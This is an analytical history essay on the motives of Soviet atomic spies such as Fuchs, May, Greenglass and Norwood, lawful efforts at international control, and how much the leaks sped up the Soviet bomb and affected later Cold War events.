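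Fuchs pleaded guilty on 1 March 1950 to four charges under the Official Secrets Act. The trial lasted an hour and a half. His own barrister attributed the crime to loyalty, arguing that a communist in any country who obtained information would automatically put his allegiance to the communist idea first. The judge, Lord Goddard, gave him the maximum sentence of fourteen years. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*, quote Goddard telling Fuchs that he had betrayed other scientists' secrets as well as his own and might have brought the gravest suspicion on his friends. Other scientists had already come under suspicion. On the day news of the arrest came out, MI5 applied for warrants to intercept the communications of several atomic scientists. Peierls's wife, Genia, wrote to Fuchs in custody that even scientists' friends would now suspect them, because if Fuchs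 could do it, other scientists could too.

Fuchs served just over nine years in prison and then settled in East Germany. His doubts of 1949 evidently did not last, since he later told a Western visitor that the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov was a traitor who deserved a harsher punishment than exile from Moscow.

### Money as evidence of motive

Soviet officers recorded what they paid their sources and what the sources refused to take. They had reason to be accurate, because they needed to know how to keep each source working. Neither loyalty nor balance explains the informant with the cover name "Quantum". In 1943 Moscow, knowing that he was short of cash, suggested letting him believe that his pay would depend on the importance of what he supplied. That November it dismissed him as unreliable because he was "swayed only by money".

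Fuchs, by contrast, seems to have been concerned for the Soviet Union. In January 1944 Moscow told its New York station that he worked on an ideological basis and drew no regular pay, but would not turn down a gift of money. But when his courier offered him 1,000 dollars in February 1945, half as an allowance and half as a bonus, he refused it, saying that the Soviet side needed the money more and that he was working without pay.

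After the war a Soviet officer in London offered Fuchs 200 pounds, mentioning his dependent father and his brother, who had tuberculosis. Fuchs kept 100 and returned the rest because he could not have explained suddenly having so much. At his first court hearing the prosecution read out his account of the 100 pounds. According to a CBS radio report from that day, reprinted in *1950. Klaus Fuchs Arrested in Britain* (Downs, 2017), he described it as a symbolic payment to signify his subservience to the cause. He may have been attaching this meaning to an ordinary gift to a man with a sick brother. But if he meant it, his decision to keep the 100 pounds is better evidence of his loyalty than his decision to return the rest.

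Lord Goddard, too, assumed that Fuchs had not spied for gain, according to *The Man Who Stole the H-Bomb*, a 1975 newspaper article on Papers Past. The Joint Committee's staff agreed that payment had not been an important inducement. They thought Soviet officers routinely pressed small sums on their agents to corrupt them further, to gain material for blackmail and to mark their submission. A small payment is therefore poor evidence of greed, because the spy may not have asked for it.

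The source who refused payment most firmly worked in Britain under the cover name "Eric". His name in Vassiliev's notes is Bertel Broda, assistant to the physicist Hans Halban in Cambridge from January 1942. This fits Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist and communist who worked there during the war, and "Bertel" is presumably a nickname for Engelbert. In 1942 he wrote a report on the bomb project on his own initiative and gave it to a friend to pass on. He then hesitated to meet a Soviet officer, partly because he feared the contact would be English, and he found English comrades indiscreet. He met the officer at a London Underground station in January 1943.

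By that August Moscow considered him its main source on atomic work in both Britain and the United States, because his laboratory received American reports. A year later a colleague who was leaving for Canada lent him the key to the library that held the reports, and his Soviet contacts copied the key for him. They reported that he was "completely selfless". When they once gave him more than his expenses, he was displeased and told them to give up any idea of helping him financially.

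None of this shows that Broda wanted a balance. The only motive his contacts mentioned was that he was a long-standing communist who understood the need for such work. His refusal of money rules out greed, but a loyal communist and someone who wanted a balance of power would both refuse it.

### May, Greenglass, Norwood and Pontecorvo

May's case is the best evidence for balance as a motive. He joined the British project in 1942 and moved to Montreal in January 1943. In 1945 he gave a Soviet officer a written report on atomic energy and small samples of two uranium isotopes. A Soviet cipher clerk who defected in Ottawa that September exposed him, and he confessed in February 1946. In his signed statement, May said he had thought carefully about whether it was right to make sure atomic energy was not developed only in the United States. He said he had found the affair painful but had gone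 ahead because he felt it was a contribution he could make to "the safety of mankind". He denied doing it for gain. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in May 1946.

This is close to the leaker's first claim, and May made it within about a year of the leak, before the Soviet Union had a bomb and before anyone could say that deterrence had kept the peace. But he had been a secret communist before the war, and Soviet officers sought him out because they knew it. He refused to name his contact and told his interrogators that most of what he had passed on had soon been published or was about to be. The Joint Committee's staff did not believe him, because his access went far beyond anything public even in 1951. They also saw traces of other motives, such as the duty to help an ally and the tradition of free exchange among scientists. May probably did worry about an American monopoly,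 but we don't know whether he would have done the same for any country other than the Soviet Union.

Greenglass's argument was based on the alliance with the Soviet Union. In December 1944 his wife, Ruth, returned from visiting him and reported that he was willing to describe the work at Los Alamos. He also said he knew people there who thought it necessary to keep the Soviet Union informed, as the main ally. This reason would have applied equally if the Americans had had no prospect of a monopoly, and it lost its force when the war ended. Because he was describing his colleagues' views, it is also weak evidence of his own motives. Money probably played some part. The Joint Committee's staff counted 850 dollars that he took willingly, including 150 when he first handed over secrets, and a further 5,000 shortly before his arrest in 1950, with instructions to flee to Russia through Mexico.

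In March 1942, Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University, hoped that the Soviets knew about the bomb. He feared Germany, and had just told a communist friend that the Germans were far ahead. Klehr and Haynes (2023), in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, conclude that Hiskey was already working for Soviet military intelligence by then. He later denied this to the FBI.

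Melita Norwood was a secretary at a British metals research association that did work for the atomic project. She gave her reasons only when newspapers exposed her in September 1999, at 87. She said she had acted not for money but to help prevent the defeat of a new system that had given ordinary people affordable food, education and health care. She had also thought her material might help Russia keep abreast of Britain, America and Germany. She wanted that parity for the sake of the Soviet system.

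Nobody has shown that Bruno Pontecorvo leaked anything, so he can't be counted among those who leaked to preserve a balance of power. An Italian-born reactor physicist, he worked in Canada during the war and then at Harwell. In September 1950 he disappeared with his wife and three children, travelling through Sweden and Finland. The Joint Committee's staff ranked him as the second most damaging "betrayer", after Fuchs. They conceded that he might not have passed on anything before he fled, but reasoned that Moscow now had everything he knew in any case. He never admitted to spying, and so never gave a motive.

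### Why balance and loyalty are hard to separate

| Person | Stated reason | Date of the statement | Money | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Confidence in Soviet policy; suspicion that the West was letting Germany and the Soviet Union destroy each other | January 1950 | Refused $1,000 in 1945; kept £100 after the war | Soviet Union |
| "Eric" (Engelbert Broda) | None in his own words; Soviet officers mentioned his communism | 1942 to 1944 | Refused all payment | Soviet Union |
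| Alan Nunn May | Atomic energy should not be confined to the United States; the safety of mankind | February 1946 | Took $500 | Soviet Union |
| David Greenglass | Colleagues thought that the main ally should be informed | December 1944 | Took $850, then $5,000 to flee | Soviet Union |
| Melita Norwood | To prevent the defeat of the Soviet system and help it keep abreast | September 1999 | Said that she had not acted for money | Soviet Union |
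| Bruno Pontecorvo | None; never admitted spying | None | Not established | Settled in the Soviet Union in 1950 |

A reason that someone first gives after fifty years is weak evidence of motive, even if the speaker is sincere. As with Hall's later account, hindsight favours the balance motive, since a former spy in the 1990s could be proud of helping to create a balance but hardly of trusting Stalin. This doubt applies less to Norwood's account, because loyalty to the Soviet system was unfashionable to admit in 1999 and admitting it gained her nothing.

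Early statements are flawed too. Fuchs and May were talking to interrogators, and Soviet officers liked to report that their sources were devoted. The Joint Committee's staff blamed communist recruitment and "childlike arrogance". They were writing for Congress during the Korean War and were unlikely to credit a spy with a serious argument about power. Still, the early evidence comes from both sides of the Cold War, and nearly all of it describes people whose first loyalty was to communism.

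When the spies began is better evidence of their motives than whom they chose to help. The choice of the Soviet Union fits either motive, because in 1944 it was both the country that communists believed in and the only likely rival to the United States. Norwood began spying in the 1930s, before anyone knew that a bomb was possible. Fuchs began in August 1941, when the United States was not yet at war and most physicists who worried about a monopoly were worried about a German one. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union only two months earlier, so even his suspicion that the West was prolonging the fighting probably came later. Fear of an American monopoly therefore cannot have been why either of them began. Hall and May, the two who did cite that fear, began spying in late 1944 and, by May's own account, in 1945, when American success was near. But two cases are weak evidence of a pattern,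 and Greenglass began at about the same time without giving that reason.

A spy's motive can be clearer from when he stops, because loyalty and a desire for balance may lead him to stop at different times. Someone who wants a balance has a reason to continue until the weaker side has caught up, whether or not he likes its government. Fuchs stopped because he no longer approved of what the Soviet Union was doing. This was about six months before the first Soviet test, when, as far as he knew, the United States still had its monopoly.

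## Scientists who tried to end the monopoly by lawful means

May, the physicist who spied in Canada, stopped sooner than Fuchs. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes him as saying he decided after the war that secret meetings were "no longer appropriate", because governments had officially released information and satisfactory international control seemed possible. He said this to interrogators and may have been trying to make himself look better. But if he meant it, he had concluded that the leaker's fourth claim, that no lawful means would work, was no longer true.

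Other insiders had used lawful means from the start. Most of them feared the arms race that would follow the monopoly more than the monopoly itself, so they wanted international control of the bomb rather than a second country with its own.

### Bohr's approaches to Roosevelt and Churchill

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943. In England he learned how far the bomb project had gone, and late that year he travelled to the United States to help with it. *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Meade, 2023) includes a 1964 lecture in which Oppenheimer described what Bohr did next.

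Bohr expected the wartime alliance to collapse and an arms race to follow. He thought no system of control could work unless every country could see what the others were doing, and he knew that Stalin's government would find such openness very hard to accept. He thought the best chance was to consult Moscow early, while it was still an ally and before the bomb existed. In *Bohr Letter to UN*, Bohr (1950) quoted his memorandum of July 1944, in which he warned that without timely agreement on control, the bomb could become "a perpetual menace" that outweighed any temporary advantage to its owners.

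Sir John Anderson, the British minister in charge of atomic work, supported Bohr, and Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, spoke to Roosevelt on his behalf. Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 but hardly got a chance to speak. In August he had a long talk with Roosevelt and left greatly encouraged. A month later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home. Their *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944) rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

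Oppenheimer thought Roosevelt and Churchill had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin, not a public announcement. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, seems to have shared the confusion. On 22 September Roosevelt asked Bush and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, whether Bohr could be trusted, and both vouched for him. But in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) wrote that he believed Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and British and American control after the war. The last of these was nearly the opposite of Bohr's proposal. Bush worried that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he did not say so because Cherwell was in the room.

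Roosevelt's refusal is poor evidence of how he would have answered Bohr's actual proposal, because Bohr was notoriously hard to follow and secrecy meant that few people could explain his ideas for him.

About five weeks after the Hyde Park meeting, Hall told Kurnakov that the Soviet Union ought to know about the bomb, and asked for nothing in return. Bohr also wanted Stalin to know, but from the president, as the first step towards an agreement that would bind both sides. Moscow already knew about the project from Fuchs and others, so an official approach would have added little to Stalin's knowledge of the bomb, but it would have shown him that his allies had decided to be open about it.

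In March 1945 Bohr warned that delay might make any later offer look like "an attempt at coercion". Roosevelt died in April, and Oppenheimer did not know whether Roosevelt had read the warning. In June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, agreed that the president should discuss the bomb with the Soviet Union before using it. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Oppenheimer said in 1964 that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope" that Bohr's plan would have worked, but he pointed out that Bohr had meant to change the situation in which Stalin would choose.

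### Rotblat's resignation

The Polish physicist Rotblat heard Groves say that the bomb was really meant to subdue the Soviets, which was better evidence for the first of the leaker's claims than Hall is known to have had. Rotblat wrote in *Rotblat Account* that he felt the remark betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousands every day. Bohr, who foresaw an arms race, sometimes talked to him about it. Rotblat asked to leave late in 1944, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project.

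When Rotblat decided to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that agents had made up the incriminating conversations. The chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

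Rotblat's motives may have been less simple than he later suggested. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the project partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality, and Groves feared that foreign scientists would carry what they knew around the world. Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner with Groves, so the news about Germany probably mattered more to him than the remark about Russia.

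In either case, his departure had no effect on the monopoly. The project could easily spare one physicist, and because he was ordered to keep silent, his resignation could not serve as a protest. An insider in Hall's position could have resigned the same way, but he could not have expected to influence anyone by doing so.

### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Ten days later, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent the government a reply. James Franck, a refugee from Germany, chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Roosevelt in 1939 to look into atomic weapons.

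*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most. Russian physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. A larger stockpile would not make American cities safe either, because a rival afraid of being outgunned might be tempted to strike first. This argument directly challenges the leaker's third claim, that parity is safer.

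The Franck Report proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, then offer to give it up if other countries accepted controls. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for a bomb. If governments also wanted nuclear power, the board could track every pound of uranium mined and require producers to dilute the fissile material until it was useless for weapons.

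They also thought that if agreement was hopeless, the government should put off even a demonstration, because other countries would then enter the race later and the American lead would grow. Someone who wanted to end the monopoly for its own sake would have opposed the delay.

Wikipedia's *Franck Report* says that Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June and that the Interim Committee reaffirmed its decision on 21 June. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), Oppenheimer was among the advisers who found the recommendations unpersuasive. The seven scientists were able to put their case to senior officials lawfully and within days, but they lost the argument.

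Szilard kept trying after the war. He wanted to write to Stalin about how to end the deadlock between the two countries, but he could not get permission under the Logan Act, a 1799 law restricting private dealings with foreign governments, so he addressed Stalin in a magazine article. *To Stalin* makes it plain that he would rather have sent the letter.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

Within a week of Hiroshima, the American government itself published an outline of how it had made the bomb. Groves had commissioned the report from Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. Officials believed that citizens of a democracy ought to know about something so important, and that the Soviets could find out most of the contents anyway. Groves also expected journalists and tens of thousands of former employees to start talking. The report would show them what they could discuss, and in his foreword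 he threatened anyone who went beyond it with severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

Smyth left out the implosion design and was vague about some numbers. He wrote that each splitting uranium atom releases between one and three neutrons, while the exact average, 2.5, remained secret until 1950.

The historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), judged that the Smyth Report was a great help to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers used it as a general guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for thousands of people who had to learn the subject quickly. Groves had protected the most advanced technical details, while his critics thought the general outline would save a rival more time. Gordin finds the critics "more right than wrong" for the late 1940s. Neither side knew that Fuchs and Hall had already given Moscow the implosion design, the main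 secret the report left out.

### Sudoplatov's allegations

In 1994 the retired Soviet intelligence officer Pavel Sudoplatov alleged in his memoir, *Special Tasks*, that Bohr, Oppenheimer, Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi had knowingly passed atomic secrets to Moscow. If he was right, some of the best-known advocates of lawful control also leaked secrets.

Pavel Sudoplatov's most detailed story concerned Bohr. He wrote that the first Soviet reactor would not start in November 1945, so the physicist Yakov Terletsky took a drawing to Copenhagen, and Bohr pointed to the fault. Within months of the memoir's publication, the historian Vladislav Zubok had obtained the report on this visit that the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, sent to Stalin at the time. Zubok, in *Atomic Espionage and Its Soviet "Witnesses"*, and the physicist Yuri Smirnov, in an article printed with it, show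 that the story cannot be true. Workers did not begin constructing the reactor's building until early 1946, and the reactor started without trouble that December.

Terletsky visited Bohr twice and asked him 22 questions. Smirnov compared the answers with the Smyth Report and found almost nothing that was not already public. Bohr had told British, American and Danish intelligence about the meeting beforehand, and his son sat in on it. Bohr also told Terletsky that international control was the only defence against the bomb. Beria included those words in his report to Stalin, and they were part of the message that Bohr had wanted Roosevelt to send.

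The document clears only Bohr. No evidence supports the charges against the other three, which FAS called "wholly unsubstantiated". Atomic scientists founded FAS, so it was defending its own, but Sudoplatov had been in charge of atomic intelligence for only a year and was recalling events from almost half a century earlier.

### The plan for an international authority

In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, to work out how to control atomic energy. The committee, which included Bush and Groves, appointed a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Oppenheimer was the board's leading scientist.

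Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run the plants that could produce fissile material. Countries could carry on safe work, such as most research, under licence. Earlier schemes had relied on countries promising not to make bombs and on inspectors checking that they kept their word. Acheson's committee thought such policing offered little hope if countries ran their own atomic industries. Under the new plan, a secret uranium mine would itself break the agreement, so inspectors would not have to prove what the government intended to do with it. The authority would also do its own advanced research so that its staff could recognise new dangers.

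The United States would give up its secrets in stages. Other governments would first receive enough information to judge whether the plan could work. Most of the remaining science would follow when the authority came into being, then industrial know-how, and finally how to build the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosure might save up to a year for a country that would otherwise need five to build a bomb. General Groves, who had guarded the secret, signed that estimate, so even he was prepared to consider giving a rival some help in return for a chance of control. But the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

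Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. According to Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Baruch added penalties for countries that broke the rules and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the penalties. The United States would begin destroying its bombs only once the system was in place.

The Soviet government distrusted Western inspectors and thought the United States already had an unfair advantage in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union relied on its veto for protection. A few days after Baruch spoke in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with countries destroying all nuclear weapons before setting up controls. The Americans would not disarm without a way to detect cheating.

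Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the talks "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, their distrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 American leaders had given up whatever hope they had in the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the Soviet side is less well documented. Oppenheimer considered Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the explanation, but he also called Baruch's plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

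### Whether lawful means had a fair trial

This record gives the spies' case considerable support. Bohr spoke to both Roosevelt and Churchill, and Oppenheimer helped write a plan that became the basis of American policy, yet neither scientist secured an agreement. Hall, a nineteen-year-old at Los Alamos, could hardly have expected to do better. Lawful dissent also carried risks. Gusterson points out that Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954 after giving unwelcome advice in private, while prosecutors never charged Hall.

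The spies did not wait to see whether lawful means would work. Fuchs began spying in 1941, and Hall offered to pass on secrets eight months before Franck's committee wrote its report. Neither described trying to persuade anyone in authority first. Greenglass, by his own account, refused to spy and then changed his mind overnight. He testified years later that two great powers with the bomb "would offset each other", but he is not known to have given that reason in 1944.

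The leaks may also have hurt the talks of 1946. May confessed while Lilienthal's board was still at work, which probably made Americans less willing to share secrets. More importantly, Gromyko was negotiating for a government that secretly already had the implosion design. It had less reason to accept foreign inspectors than a government that expected to wait many more years for a bomb.

The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without the leaks. After Hiroshima, Stalin told his physicists that the balance of power had been destroyed and demanded a bomb in the shortest possible time. Baruch was asking him to stop while the United States kept its own bombs. Still, nobody can be sure how Stalin would have answered if he had known only what the Americans chose to tell him. The plan's failure in 1946 therefore does not by itself prove that the spies were right in 1944, because their leaks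 may have contributed to it.

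## What the atomic leaks changed, 1945 to 1953

After the Baruch Plan failed, the American monopoly lasted until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan. Its design was essentially that of the bomb the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. To judge the leaks, we need to know how much later that test would have come without them, and what difference a longer monopoly would have made.

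### How much time the spies saved

David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet project, estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Gusterson estimates that the intelligence saved about two years. Kramer reports in *Documenting the Early Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program* that most observers in Russia and the West think the spies were vital in speeding up the first bomb.

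The earliest intelligence had little effect. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Moscow received a British report in October 1941 in which a committee of physicists concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that the work might take two or three years. Moscow did nothing with it. The German army was approaching the city, and Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. Even in May 1945, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, were asking for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, which employed more than 600,000 people by 1951.

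Hall told Kurnakov in 1944 that the Soviet Union ought to know the bomb existed, but Moscow had already known about the work for three years. The atomic bombing of Japan later did far more than any spy to make a Soviet bomb a priority. Any time the leaks saved came from the technical details.

Gordin is not sure that the leaks saved the Soviet Union any time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* he points out that Soviet scientists checked and rechecked the stolen material so laboriously that they may have used up whatever time it gained them. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Gordin's book with his reply, describes separate teams working in parallel to test what the spies had sent. Only Beria and Kurchatov saw all of it. Kurchatov could not tell his staff where his ideas came from, and he gained a reputation for remarkable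 scientific intuition.

Gordin does accept that the spies spared the Soviet Union a great deal of uncertainty. This mattered to people who feared prison or execution if the test failed. It also reduced the chance of a long delay from choosing the wrong design. But checking a working design is normally quicker than inventing one, so it is hard to believe that the spies saved no time.

American forecasts are a rough check on Holloway's estimate, because the forecasters did not allow for espionage. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, quotes a CIA memorandum of September 1948 that gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet test and mid-1953 as the probable one. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz had predicted in 1946 that the Soviets would need about five years. Both forecasts fit Holloway's estimate but support it only weakly. Gordin found that people kept saying "five years"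 whatever year it was, and Groves told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need twenty.

### Why the design mattered when uranium was scarce

The simpler bomb design needs a large amount of uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Plutonium avoids this problem because a reactor can run on natural uranium and turn some of the common uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can then extract.

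But plutonium from a reactor will not work in the simple design. Some of its atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons, which would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully come together. The bomb would blow itself apart with little effect. Plutonium therefore needs implosion, which is much faster. Implosion also requires less of the scarce material, because the critical mass falls with the square of the density. If the explosives double the density, a quarter of the plutonium is enough.

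The Soviet Union badly needed this solution. Gordin reports that a trust under Groves controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would get uranium. A Soviet team searching Germany had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Large deposits were found in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. But Soviet enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so the first bomb had to use plutonium.

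The spies had given the Soviet Union the implosion design, which helped it manage with less of the uranium ore that Groves had tried to control. Fuchs had also warned that spontaneous fission would keep a plutonium gun from working. Soviet physicists had been unable to discover the problem because they had no plutonium to measure. Schweber and Wellerstein consider this warning the most valuable thing Moscow learned from Los Alamos.

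The leaks helped much less with producing the fuel. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, but he had to shut down the first plutonium production reactor for about a year. According to Gordin, the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet industry delayed the project most. The implosion leak therefore saved only the time beyond the summer of 1949 that Soviet physicists would have needed to work out implosion themselves.

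That delay probably had a limit. Holloway says the first Soviet bomb would have been the simple uranium type if enriched uranium had been available earlier. So even if Soviet physicists had never solved implosion, they could have built a uranium bomb once their plants had produced enough material, in 1951 or soon afterwards. This makes Holloway's estimate of two or three years saved more plausible than a much longer one.

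### What the United States did with its monopoly

The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* shows that the United States had few atomic weapons for most of its monopoly on them.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 |
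| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |

The government kept these numbers secret even from Congress. Military planners did not expect such an arsenal to win a war quickly. Most imagined a long European war in which conventional forces would still do much of the fighting, as the historian Barton Bernstein notes in his part of the symposium on Gordin's book.

The American atomic monopoly did not prevent Stalin from blocking the land routes to West Berlin in 1948. Truman refused to endorse planning for the use of atomic weapons in the crisis and ordered that war plans rely on conventional forces, to the dismay of his defence secretary, James Forrestal. The Western powers supplied the city by air.

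Holloway thinks the American monopoly may even have made Stalin more stubborn. Stalin wanted his own bomb as soon as possible, but until he had it he meant to deny the Americans any diplomatic advantage from theirs. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves, and he accused Molotov, his foreign minister, of being too soft on the West. He did not expect an American attack, and he thought the next great war was twenty or thirty years away.

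The benefits of the monopoly are harder to identify. Waltz thought it may have contributed to the Soviet withdrawal from Azerbaijan in 1946, and it may have discouraged Stalin from turning the Berlin crisis into a war. Bernstein doubts that it deterred much, because he doubts that Stalin intended any military expansion. The monopoly did not get Soviet troops out of eastern Europe or stop the communists from winning in China.

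Some American officers wanted to wage preventive war before the monopoly ended, and the Joint Chiefs' advice of September 1945 dates from this period. The Soviet test did not end the talk of preventive war. It gave advocates a new reason for urgency, and General Twining was still arguing for war in 1953. Truman and Eisenhower both rejected the idea.

Soviet leaders took the danger seriously enough to bluff. In November 1947 Molotov declared that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Gordin explains that such hints could deter a pre-emptive strike. Once the Soviet Union had a bomb, however, it kept quiet, in case an announcement provoked an attack before it had built up a stockpile. An American weather plane detected radioactive debris from the test on 3 September 1949, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Because the Soviet Union kept quiet, an insider who hoped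 that its bomb would restrain Washington was relying on the Americans to discover it.

The four years of monopoly give only limited support to the claim that a sole owner is dangerous. Truman was cautious with the bomb after 1945, even in a serious crisis. But he had few weapons for most of that time, and the stockpile was growing fast when the monopoly ended. Hall worried about what a later American government might do, and Truman's restraint with 50 bombs does not show how a different president would have behaved with 800.

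### The bomb and Stalin's approval of the Korean War

The most serious charge against the leaks is that they helped start the Korean War. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin for permission to invade the South. Weathersby (2002), in *Should We Fear This?*, quotes the record of their conversation. Stalin refused because the northern army was not strong enough, American troops were still in the South, and an attack would break the agreement dividing the country. He agreed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test.

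A Soviet summary of Stalin's talks with Kim Il Sung in April 1950 lists what had changed. The communists had won in China and could now help North Korea, and the United States had let them win. China and the Soviet Union had signed an alliance. Information from the United States suggested that the Americans did not want to interfere, and this mood was "reinforced by the fact that the USSR now has the atomic bomb".

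The document is direct evidence that the bomb was one of Stalin's reasons. Weathersby thinks the information about American policy mattered most. She suggests that a Soviet spy in Washington had passed on a December 1949 strategy paper that left the Asian mainland outside the American defence line. Stalin was still nervous. He told Kim Il Sung that Soviet troops would not fight and insisted that Kim get Mao Zedong's approval first.

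Other historians give the bomb less weight or leave it out. Kim Donggil (2011), in *Stalin's Korean U-Turn*, points out that Moscow refused another North Korean request on 24 September 1949, less than four weeks after the test. In October Stalin rebuked his ambassador for allowing provocations against the South, and in December he agreed with Mao on the need for several years of peace. Kim argues that the decisive change came in January 1950, when a new treaty with China forced Stalin to give up privileges there. Shen, in *Revisiting Stalin's and Mao's Motivations in the Korean War*, thinks Stalin wanted a war in the region because the treaty would then let him keep using the naval base at Port Arthur and a railway in northern China.

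Stalin may even have wanted the Americans to intervene in Korea. The Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* discusses an August 1950 letter in which he seems to welcome the prospect of the United States and China fighting each other. But he wrote it after the Americans had intervened, when eastern European leaders were questioning his decision to stay away from the United Nations Security Council, so he had good reason to present a miscalculation as a plan.

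Stalin refused to approve the invasion in the autumn of 1949, so the bomb alone was not enough to change his mind. But he might not have approved it later without the bomb, which may have mattered only once other conditions were in place. Still, he knew his position was weak. Weathersby told American RadioWorks that the Soviet Union then had neither a stockpile nor the means to deliver a bomb, and that Stalin was still terrified of war with the United States in the autumn of 1950. The leaks probably contributed modestly to his decision.

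### The hydrogen bomb and the slow arrival of parity

Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. His scientific advisers had opposed it, some on moral grounds. In early March he secretly ordered the work to go faster. In April his officials completed NSC-68, a paper calling for military spending to roughly triple, and the Korean War persuaded him to accept most of it.

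The Soviet test sped up these decisions, but American physicists had been discussing a hydrogen bomb since the war and would probably have built one eventually. Schweber and Wellerstein warn against treating the test as the cause of everything that followed in the Cold War.

Soviet scientists had recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949. Beria did nothing until he heard Truman's announcement, and Stalin signed the orders within a month. Espionage mattered much less for this weapon than for the atomic bomb. In 1948 Fuchs had passed on early American ideas, which reached one Soviet group. Andrei Sakharov, who worked in a group that did not receive them, devised the design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953.

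The leaker's second claim, that the leak will create parity, was wrong for many years. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok write in a Cold War International History Project bulletin (1994) that the Soviet army was still waiting for its first atomic weapons when Stalin died in March 1953. Holloway estimates that the Soviet stockpile was about a tenth the size of the American one for most of the 1950s. Moscow decided to match American numbers only after the Cuban crisis of 1962. A defender of the leaks can cite Waltz's argument that a small force is enough to deter, but in the early 1950s the Soviet Union could not be sure of delivering even a few bombs.

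Deterrence became stronger later. Nikita Khrushchev, who became party leader in 1953, said he could not sleep after his first briefing on nuclear weapons. In 1961 he and President Kennedy assured each other that they both knew what a war would mean. Yet Khrushchev also made nuclear threats, and the men who replaced him accused him of taking the world to the brink of war three times. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that he had worked on the bomb because the Soviet Union needed a deterrent and because the world was safer with more than one nuclear power.

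The spies do not deserve most of the credit or blame for this later history. If the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1952 without their help, both sides would still have had nuclear weapons when Khrushchev faced Kennedy in 1961.

### The damage to trust between governments

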